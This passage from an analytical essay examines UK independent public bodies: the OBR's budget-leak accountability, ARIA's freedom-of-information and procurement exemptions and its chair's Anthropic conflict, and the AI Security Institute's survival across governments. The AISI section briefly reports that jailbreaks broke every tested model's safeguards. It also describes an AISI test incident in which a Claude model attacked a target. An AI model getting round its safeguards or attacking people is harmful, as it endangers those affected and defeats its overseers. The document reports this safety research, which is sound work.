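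The OBR cannot comment on the merits of a policy or assess alternatives, but within those limits it has complete discretion over how it works. It must evaluate its past forecasts every year, and outside experts have reviewed it three times. The third review, in February 2025, recommended a rolling budget covering at least three years to help the OBR plan ahead. That summer the government fixed its funding for the next two years at the 2025-26 level. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) counts this as meeting the recommendation, although inflation will reduce what the money can buy. Setting funding for several years at once gives a government fewer chances to punish an unwelcome forecast by cutting the budget.

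### The budget without a forecast

The 2011 act did not require a chancellor to get a forecast before announcing large tax cuts. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England stepped in to protect pension funds, and Truss resigned the next month. The missing forecast was part of the reason for the sell-off, because investors had to guess how much the government would have to borrow. They were also worried about the size of the cuts, and interest rates were rising worldwide.

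Truss's government had bypassed the OBR without repealing any of the act. The Labour government elected in 2024 closed this gap with the Budget Responsibility Act, which, as the OBR explains, requires any announcement of large tax or spending measures to come with an OBR assessment. If the Treasury does not request one, the OBR must produce it anyway. The chancellor can still go ahead with the measures, but can no longer keep their costs from the public by not requesting an assessment.

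Parliament has since slightly reduced the duties of the OBR, which now judges once a year, rather than twice, whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules. The OBR still publishes two full forecasts a year, so outsiders can check the second against the rules for themselves.

### How the OBR answered for its own mistake

On 26 November 2025, people outside the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) opened its forecast on its website before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced her budget. The forecast contained the main details of the budget, and they could open it early because the website's protections had not been set up properly.

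The chair, Richard Hughes, apologised to the Treasury Committee that day and announced an investigation, overseen by Baroness Hogg, who chaired the OBR's oversight board (Hughes (2025), in *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP*). After a five-day investigation, the investigators called the error the "worst failure" in the OBR's 15 years, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*, and blamed weak IT and leadership failures. Hughes resigned on 1 December, the day the report came out, and took full responsibility for the shortcomings it found (RNZ's *Head of UK budget watchdog quits after early release* (2025)). The Treasury Committee questioned his two remaining colleagues the next day.

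This comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it. The OBR had to explain itself to a committee that could question it, and its chair lost his job. Its independence did not prevent this and may even have made responsibility clearer, because a minister could tell the Commons that the OBR's budget had grown by 45% since 2021-22 and that it had full discretion over how to spend it (Westminster Brief's *OBR*).

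A government could use a mistake like this as a pretext to remove an awkward chair. Hughes had just written to the committee, after the forecast came out, to explain how it had developed, and his letter contradicted some of the speculation about the budget. But the OBR's own non-executives led the investigation, and Reeves could not have dismissed him without the committee's agreement. The two remaining leaders reported in June 2026 that nobody in government had pressed them to change their analysis during the year. They had an interest in saying so, though they would also have had good reason to complain if anyone had.

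The mistake left the OBR somewhat less separate from government. On the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, which also examined earlier releases, it now publishes its most sensitive reports on the government's main website, where the Treasury posted the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the OBR still decides what its reports contain. An AI evaluation body also has secrets, including details of unreleased models, and could likewise use a larger organisation's secure systems while keeping control of its findings.

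Replacing Hughes took much longer than investigating him. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the committee approved Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor, in July 2026. The committee can use its veto to stop a chancellor from appointing a loyalist, but it has no power to make the chancellor fill a vacancy.

In September the Treasury Committee rejected calls to change the OBR's position fundamentally. It argued in *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) that critics often wanted reform in the hope of having more money to spend. The OBR has now worked under governments of both main parties, which Hungary's council barely had time to do.

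### Do councils improve budgets?

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used an IMF dataset of the 39 councils operating at the end of 2016 to test whether official forecasts were more accurate, and governments kept more closely to their fiscal rules, where a council existed. Their method allows for lasting differences between countries, so it does not credit a council for careful budgeting that its country has always practised.

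They found that countries with a council complied better with their rules and had more accurate, and possibly less optimistic, forecasts. They call this evidence tentative. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from councils that write the official forecast themselves, as the OBR does. That part of the gain would not show that a council can improve a government's work by criticising it.

A harder problem is that governments already inclined to discipline tend to create strong councils. Suppose a debt crisis turns voters against borrowing, and they elect a cautious government that sets up a council and also starts to make more realistic forecasts. The forecasts would then improve after the council opened even if it had achieved nothing. Allowing for lasting differences between countries does not solve this, because the country's attitude changed at the same time. The timing poses a similar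 problem here to the one in Dom's study of African tax agencies. Two-thirds of the budget councils date from after 2007, when the financial crisis was forcing many governments to change course.

Councils that governments created under outside pressure could help to separate the two effects. In the dataset, 18 of the 39 councils fall into this group, mostly in EU countries, where European law required independent monitoring of budgets. These governments had less choice about whether to have a council, but they still had a say in how strong to make it. Beetsma and colleagues also suspect that a council without much political support at home has less influence. So even if these councils showed weak results, a well-supported one might still be effective.

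The dataset also handles cases like Hungary's poorly. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis wrote in *Uncertain times in Hungary* (Mainly Macro, 2012) that the government had "effectively abolished" the council, yet the IMF's list shows it as operating since 2009. A study that records only whether a country has a council would treat Kopits's team of economists and its unpaid replacement as the same.

Studies of how councils are designed are therefore more useful. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, which introduced the first version of the dataset, linked better forecasts and fiscal performance to four features: day-to-day independence from politics, a role in producing or publicly assessing budget forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and an explicit duty to monitor fiscal rules. These links are also associations, and a government that wants fiscal discipline is more likely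 to allow all four features.

Newer councils more often have legal guarantees of their budgets and access to information, while older ones rely more on reputation and established practice. Some newer councils still lack the money and staff to use their rights. Many also benefit from "comply or explain" rules, which require a government that rejects the council's view to give its reasons in public. These rules leave the decision with elected politicians but make a finding harder to ignore, although Beetsma and colleagues describe experience with them as mixed.

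The number of fiscal councils has grown, but many governments still break fiscal rules. Alonso and colleagues found that large and persistent breaches of debt and deficit limits remained common, and that two-thirds of countries with rules had revised them since the pandemic, often without complying any better afterwards. Governments might have borrowed even more without councils, but many evidently tolerate the criticism.

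## The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, exempted from disclosure by law

A statute helps the Office for Budget Responsibility publish forecasts a chancellor may dislike. Parliament gave a different kind of protection to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific research with a high chance of failure. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* stops ministers from closing ARIA for ten years and exempts it from freedom of information law and the procurement rules.

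ARIA copies the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet and is now called DARPA. Programme managers choose an ambitious goal and have wide freedom in how they fund work towards it, including grants, prizes and stakes in companies. The government committed £800 million, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), and expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its goals. ARIA works alongside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, so it is a bypass in much the sense Prado and Trebilcock describe.

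ARIA's early backers were Boris Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings. Cummings left Downing Street in late 2020 and Johnson in September 2022, both before ARIA formally came into existence in January 2023. The Government Digital Service began to lose its authority when Francis Maude left, but ARIA's exemptions were already law by the time Johnson left.

### What the act removed

The Freedom of Information Act mainly covers bodies on a list, and Parliament exempted ARIA by leaving it off. No clause of the 2022 act that created ARIA states this exemption, but the act amends several other laws, on matters such as data protection and tax, to cover ARIA as well as public authorities under the Freedom of Information Act. Those amendments were needed only because ARIA is not one of those authorities. Ministers can add a body to the list by order if a statute created it and ministers appoint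 any of its members. ARIA appears to meet both conditions, so a government could probably end the exemption without a new act.

ARIA is still exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. The 2022 act exempted it from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. That provision now appears as repealed, but the Procurement Act 2023, which replaced the regulations, lists ARIA as an excluded authority, alongside the intelligence services. The separate exemption from the Scottish regulations still stands.

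ARIA can also hire its own staff, who are not civil servants, and arrange secondments. It has less freedom over pay, because the minister responsible for it must approve the terms it offers. The minister could approve a general pay policy instead of considering each salary. Even so, Parliament kept a control that can cause delay while exempting ARIA from disclosure, which rarely causes delay.

### The case for buying without the usual rules

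James Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised Johnson on science and technology and helped create ARIA, explained the procurement exemption in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. He said the pandemic had given ARIA's designers a "live tutorial" in how regulations could paralyse a bureaucracy. They asked whether an agency like ARIA could have bought Covid tests, assembled the right experts and run a trial quickly. They also had in mind the story that ARPA's director had approved about $1 million for its computer network after a 20-minute conversation.

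Phillips's main example only partly supports the exemption. In April 2020 he and others began pressing the government to use rapid tests, which are less sensitive than laboratory tests but can reach far more people. Officials did not accept the argument until July. By his account, they lacked the scientific knowledge to judge it, and the regulations required every test to be at least as accurate as a laboratory one. An exemption from procurement rules would not have changed either problem. It might still have helped indirectly, because an agency that could buy and try the tests would have had evidence to show officials sooner.

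The health department bought protective equipment without competition that year and often wasted it, which is a reason not to read too much into the pandemic. ARIA faces a different problem because it mostly pays for research that nobody has done before, and it is hard to run a competition on price and specification when the buyer cannot specify the result.

### The argument over freedom of information

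The government argued that answering information requests would burden ARIA's small staff and that the agency needed to be able to tolerate failure. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, objected to the exemption, as did campaigners and some MPs.

Answering freedom of information requests would have been a real burden for ARIA, but public bodies can refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. DARPA, the agency that ARIA was meant to resemble, has to answer requests under the American freedom of information law.

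The point about failure is stronger, because a programme manager who expects newspapers to report every abandoned project may choose safer ones, which would defeat the agency's purpose. But the act already deals with some of this risk by expressly allowing ARIA to give particular weight to the benefits of research that is likely to fail. The exemption also extends well beyond failed experiments, to ARIA's contracts, its spending on itself and its handling of conflicts of interest.

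Tolerance of failure also makes outside scrutiny more valuable. People can judge a tax agency by its revenue, or a vaccine buyer by whether the vaccines arrive. If most of ARIA's projects are expected to fail, a poor record could mean that its managers were bold or that they were careless. To tell which, outsiders need to see how the managers made their decisions.

### The controls that remained

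Parliament kept more controls than ARIA's reputation for secrecy might suggest:

| Control | What the act provides |
|---|---|
| Audit | The head of the National Audit Office examines the accounts every year, and the minister sends them to Parliament |
| Annual report | ARIA reports on its work each year, and the minister sends the report to Parliament |
| Information for ministers | ARIA must give the minister any information requested for overseeing it, even if it is confidential, with exceptions for legal privilege and data protection |
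| National security | The minister can give ARIA binding directions, block the appointment of an executive or remove one |
| Complaints | The Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate ARIA |
| Records | ARIA's documents are public records from the moment it creates them |

Ministers and auditors can therefore find out much about ARIA, but the public has to rely on them or on what ARIA chooses to release. The act allows ARIA to publish scientific knowledge but does not require it to. The public can get some information indirectly. Anyone can use freedom of information law to ask ARIA's parent department for documents ARIA has sent it, although the department may have grounds to refuse. Select committees can also question ARIA's leaders. In September 2025, MPs asked ARIA's chair and chief executive 73 questions at a hearing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced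 Research and Invention Agency*, 2025).

The act protects ARIA's executives from politicians better than it protects the chair. After the first chief executive, whom the minister appointed, the chair chooses the executives, and the minister can veto or remove them only on national security grounds. But the minister appoints the chair and can dismiss the chair on any grounds the minister "considers appropriate". A government could therefore steer ARIA by appointing a compliant chair and waiting for the executives' jobs to fall vacant. The Treasury Committee's veto gives the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility more protection.

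### How safe ARIA is from closure

A minister cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the act passed. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve it must consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The long guarantee suits an agency whose projects may take many years to produce results, and it prevents a minister from hastily closing ARIA after early failures.

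After 2032 the same section makes ARIA easier to close than many statutory bodies, because ministers will need only regulations. They normally need a new act to abolish a body that Parliament created. Parliament could also repeal the act before 2032 by a simple majority, which is all Hungary's parliament needed to rewrite the law on its Fiscal Council.

The act does not guarantee ARIA any money either. Under it, the minister "may" make grants and attach conditions to them. The £800 million was a promise in policy documents and spending reviews. A hostile government could therefore stop funding ARIA without closing it. Any government can also use the grant conditions to bring back some ordinary controls. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy expected the conditions to require ARIA to follow the principles in *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook.

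### The chair's job at Anthropic

Matt Clifford, who had a background in commercialising technology, became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role*. He also helped found the government's AI taskforce and later wrote an AI action plan for Keir Starmer, then prime minister. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, as managing director of international affairs. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The job was full-time, but he intended to stay on as chair of ARIA.

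Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), said that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research that ARIA pays for involves AI. She asked four questions about it:

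- How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had it carried out before agreeing that Clifford could keep both roles?
- What would prevent anyone from sharing commercially valuable information that ARIA held?
- Would the government ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person stands aside from the decisions affected?

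ARIA replied through the press that the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust" safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which drew on reporting by Sifted. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence to use its technology, as it had with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled these with outside lawyers. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also said Clifford's new job would not conflict with his work at ARIA. Nobody accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

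Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September. He wrote that he did not want his new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. These accounts could both be true, since he could have chosen to leave because he expected the criticism to continue. He agreed to the government's request to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor.

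A second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, which oversees ARIA's parent department, was annoyed that the department had not told it directly about the resignation. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish its assessment and asked whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

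The science minister replied to Onwurah on 18 September (McDonald, 2026). Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the general code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the department's most senior official agreed that Clifford could stay if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. For the remaining weeks, the department also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and required it to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. The minister also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures for such conflicts.

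The letter dealt with most of what Onwurah had asked, but it did not explain why officials had thought the August safeguards sufficient, or directly answer her last question, about when a conflict is too serious for recusal. That question was the most important of the four, because recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few identifiable decisions. If ARIA were choosing between Anthropic and a competitor, Clifford could leave the room. It is much harder for a chair to stand aside from setting the agency's overall direction, or from choosing the executives who will decide how much to spend on AI. A promise not to use confidential information is also hard for others to check.

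The department had reasons to try to manage the conflict. An agency that funds new technology benefits from a chair who understands the industry, and barring everyone with an outside interest would rule out many of the best candidates. Officials also assessed the conflict before the job became public. But Clifford's new job was to represent an AI company to governments while he chaired a government agency that bought from that company and funded research in its field. Even if the safeguards had worked, outsiders would have had to take that on trust.

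ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law probably made little difference to how the dispute ended. The company announced the job itself, the department held the assessment, and MPs could demand an explanation from ministers. The exemption matters more afterwards, because a journalist who wanted to know how often Clifford had stood aside, or what ARIA was paying Anthropic, would have no right to ask ARIA for the records.

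### Protection from closure without secrecy

Parliament gave ARIA its ten-year guarantee and its exemption from disclosure in the same act, but other bodies have one without the other. UKRI and the Office for Budget Responsibility both have a statutory footing but must answer freedom of information requests. In the United States, the Trump administration claims that the US DOGE Service is exempt from disclosure, although no statute protects it from closure.

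A minister cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation until at least 2032, so the agency can withstand embarrassing headlines better than most public bodies. Its chair resigned within five days of a public controversy, and neither committee's letter suggested closing ARIA. Someone could argue that ARIA also needs its exemption from disclosure, because public failures make an agency easier for its enemies to attack, but that argument would better suit an agency that a minister could close at any time.

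## The UK AI Security Institute under three prime ministers

Parliament wrote ARIA's protections into law under Boris Johnson, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Matt Clifford also helped to found, has never had its own act. AISI began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and Rishi Sunak's personal backing. It continued under his successor, Keir Starmer, and has worked under Andy Burnham since July 2026.

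| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sunak's government announces the taskforce |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes its chair |
| November 2023 | Sunak turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |
| July 2024 | Starmer becomes prime minister |
| February 2025 | The government renames the body the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | Burnham becomes prime minister; one of the institute's own tests goes wrong |
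| September 2026 | Anthropic releases a model without giving it to the institute |
| October 2026 | The government announces that early access will continue; the institute's director appears before MPs |
| November 2026 | The institute's directors write to Burnham about the pace of AI development |

### From a taskforce to a directorate

The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce. A month after announcing it, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting and reports Sunak's recollection that the three men told him AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. The £100 million was already public, so the meeting probably influenced the taskforce's work more than the decision to create it.

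In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, a reporting line almost as short as the one Kate Bingham had demanded. He had invested in many AI companies and agreed to sell his stakes in those building the most general models. Recusal would have worked less well, because almost anything the taskforce did could have affected the value of those stakes.

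In November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. It became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a team with no legal existence separate from the department. Hogarth stayed as chair, but a director now ran the institute from inside the department's hierarchy. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024-25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. That promise was only a policy, and any later government could rename, move or close the institute without Parliament's approval.

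### Which controls the government relaxed

Pay changed the most. AISI has advertised research engineer posts at £65,000 to £145,000, outside the pay framework that departments normally use for digital specialists. More than half of the top figure is a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. The full £145,000 is about double what departments typically paid senior digital specialists in 2023, but far below what the leading AI companies offer.

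Recruitment changed less. AISI runs its own hiring, with technical tests and interviews by researchers, and it can borrow people from universities and companies. But most of its staff are civil servants, so it generally has to choose them on merit after an open competition. They also need security checks before they start.

The government gave AISI priority on public supercomputers, part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion, instead of exempting it from procurement rules for computing. Researchers could therefore start large experiments without first buying the machines.

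The controls that apply after AISI has acted stayed in place. Because AISI is part of a department, freedom of information law covers it, although officials can withhold material on grounds such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The National Audit Office audits its spending, and a senior official must answer to Parliament for it. The government relaxed mainly the controls that cause delay and kept those that don't, which is nearly the reverse of what Parliament did for ARIA.

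According to Hogarth, the department had one researcher working on the most advanced AI when he arrived in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and says it had more than 100 by June 2026. It published its first results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024. In November 2024 it published its first detailed report on a model tested before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it examined with its American counterpart. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after.

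This is quick for a government laboratory, but that first pre-release report still came 19 months after the taskforce was announced. It is also hard to say how much the exemptions contributed, because a team with £66 million a year and the prime minister's attention might have grown quickly under ordinary rules. The pay allowance probably mattered most, since few people who could work at OpenAI would have accepted half the salary AISI offered.

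### A new name and a missing bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in oliritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). The institute's founder was out of office, but the new government's stated plans for AI went further than his.

In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived. It said its predecessor had never funded them. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and to give the institute its promised statutory footing, as an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

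In February 2025 Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Many people took the new name as a gesture towards Washington, because Donald Trump had returned to office a month earlier and his vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked what he saw as excessive worry about AI safety.

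Kyle gave Parliament a different account of the renaming, telling the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the government had to consider dangers arising "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's research supports him, since its programme in 2026 still included alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and control (how to supervise one that does not). Kyle dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and gave up some of its work on social harms, which made the institute harder for Trump's officials to dismiss.

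The bill did not appear, and ministers' answers about it became vaguer:

- In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the institute's commitment to scientific research on serious risks.
- In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, wrote in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", by whoever already oversees the industry using it. He described the institute's role as building evidence.
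- In September 2026 Narayan (2026), by now the minister for AI, told a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In two years the government had gone from announcing a law to considering whether to introduce one. The delay is defensible, because a law drafted in 2024 would have described models that were obsolete by 2026. Waiting also had few downsides for ministers as long as companies kept handing over their models voluntarily.

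### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham took office in the third week of July 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026). He soon closed the institute's parent department and moved science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Royal Statistical Society noted this change in a letter to Narayan that August. Burnham also gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

AISI's work seems to have survived the reorganisation intact, although changes like this can end a small unit. It is now harder to tell who is responsible for the institute. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new department. The Cabinet Office answers press questions about the institute, but on 30 November the institute's website still listed it under the department that Burnham had abolished.

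Until that autumn, AISI also had someone inside Downing Street. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had become Starmer's adviser on AI, and she kept both jobs when Burnham arrived. This gave the institute a direct way to get its findings to the prime minister, but Leung's duties could conflict, because she held a senior post at the body that tested AI companies' models while also helping to attract the industry's investment. When she stepped down, Narayan thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, which are areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

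Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Burnham did not immediately name a new adviser. The institute still had a leader who knew Downing Street well, because its director, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

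### The model that stayed in America

The worst threat to the institute's work in these years came from Washington. At the start of September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to selected American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the news led to fears in Britain that only the American government would come to test the most advanced AI.

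Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. In practice the ban was not complete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Mythos 5.1 and had let the institute test it first, perhaps because American officials had already seen it.

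Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the withheld model in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and pointed to Narayan's promotion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He had reportedly lobbied for this himself, and he partly credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI was still testing the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

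A patron helped here, because a director in a middling directorate could not have negotiated with the White House. But Burnham and Narayan could only ask. The statutory footing Kyle had promised would not have been enough either. A British law can penalise a company that sells an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there.

### The directors' letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript.

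In the first passage, the directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they concluded, again with great uncertainty, that if nothing changed AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and that this could do serious harm.

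Burnham used the letter to introduce four principles for Britain's coming G20 presidency. People should be able to control AI systems at every level, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and everyone should aim for uses that benefit the public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented the central idea as humans always keeping control. Burnham's office published the letter that afternoon, and the institute posted it under the directors' names as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

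Few public bodies of this size can send a prime minister a warning and hear him read it aloud a day later. The timing was convenient for Burnham, who needed a reason to announce a change of policy and received one from his own officials the evening before, or close to it. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and that his intervention had come partly from the institute. The directors may still have written exactly what they thought, and their repeated emphasis on uncertainty makes the letter look less like a speechwriter's work. But no rule obliged Burnham to publish it. If the directors had written that his policy was inadequate, they would have needed his permission to make that public, or the courage to do it without permission. The Office for Budget Responsibility can publish a forecast that embarrasses the chancellor because it has a statutory duty to publish forecasts.

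### Why it survived

One explanation is that every main party has supported the institute. Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, Labour kept it, and Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called its work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But supporting the institute has been fairly easy for the parties, because it is cheap by the standards of government, cannot block anything a minister wants to do, and has made fewer enemies than the Government Digital Service did.

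Its usefulness probably matters more. Without the institute, ministers would have to rely on the companies for information about unreleased models. In May 2026, for example, AISI published tests showing that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. Narayan cited the finding when he reported to Parliament on AI risks in September. The institute also gives Britain a standing in international discussions that it could not claim as a developer of AI. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as keeping the country in touch with the United States and China, though on a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. Sunak could use the institute for a summit, Starmer's ministers for national security, and Burnham for the G20.

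The institute has also been lucky. AI kept advancing quickly, which made a body that studies it look farsighted. Key people stayed in government or returned after a change of prime minister. Above all, both of Sunak's successors came from a party that had promised to regulate AI more strictly than he had. No prime minister has yet taken office believing that the institute was a mistake, or wanting to use its people and its knowledge of unreleased models for another purpose. The US Digital Service survived two changes of president, but the third brought in a president who wanted to use it for another purpose.

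It therefore seems that Labour kept the institute because it was useful, and that luck best explains why it has never had to depend on a law. Its record is also only three and a half years long, and SUNAT, Peru's tax agency, was doing well at that age but declined later.

### Has the industry captured it?

AISI depends on the companies it tests, and from the start they were slow to cooperate. At the Bletchley summit, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet done so for their latest models, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed some early access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. The companies also objected that they did not know how long the tests would take or what would happen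 if a model did badly. By the end of 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute models before release.

The government also wants other things from these companies. On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. In July 2025 he signed another with OpenAI, which covered investment in Britain, the use of AI in government and sharing technical information with the institute. Neither agreement gave a company any say over test results, but they mean that a blunt report from AISI could annoy a firm that another part of government is trying to attract.

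People have moved in both directions between the industry and the government's work on AI safety:

| Person | Earlier job | Role in government | Later job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Led a team at OpenAI | The institute's chief technology officer; adviser to Starmer and Burnham | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Stanford |
| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The institute's chief scientist | Co-founder of Resolution |
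| Matt Clifford | Investor in start-ups | Helped to found the taskforce; adviser to Starmer | Managing director at Anthropic |
| Lord Booth-Smith | Political adviser | Sunak's chief of staff | Head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | Chancellor | Prime minister who founded the institute | Senior adviser to Anthropic |

Anthropic has hired Rishi Sunak, who backed the institute's founding, along with his chief of staff and one of the people who set up the taskforce. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs described Sunak as the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit and noted that he had been accountable for numerous decisions affecting AI companies. None of the three worked as a tester at the institute. The worry is that officials who have watched their former bosses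 join a company may expect similar jobs and hesitate to offend it.

The institute's publications are the best evidence against capture. In May 2024 it reported that all the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had examined. The report also said that some newer models took far longer to break.

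These findings are unwelcome to an industry that advertises its safeguards, but they are limited as evidence because the 2024 report did not name the models, and a finding that everyone's safeguards fail gives no company much to complain about. It would be stronger evidence if AISI published something damaging about one named company while it needed that company's next model. AISI came close in October 2026, shortly after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, when it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the July test that went wrong and found that telling Anthropic's model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. They also reported that newer Claude models behaved better.

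This evidence cannot show whether the institute decided not to run a test or softened a paragraph before publication. The published record does rule out the crudest form of capture, in which a public body just says what the industry wants. The withheld model also suggests that Anthropic's ties to former British officials made little difference once the White House made a request.

### Slow to meet Parliament

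In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee got no confirmation for almost two months. When institute staff replied, they proposed a date during the autumn party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

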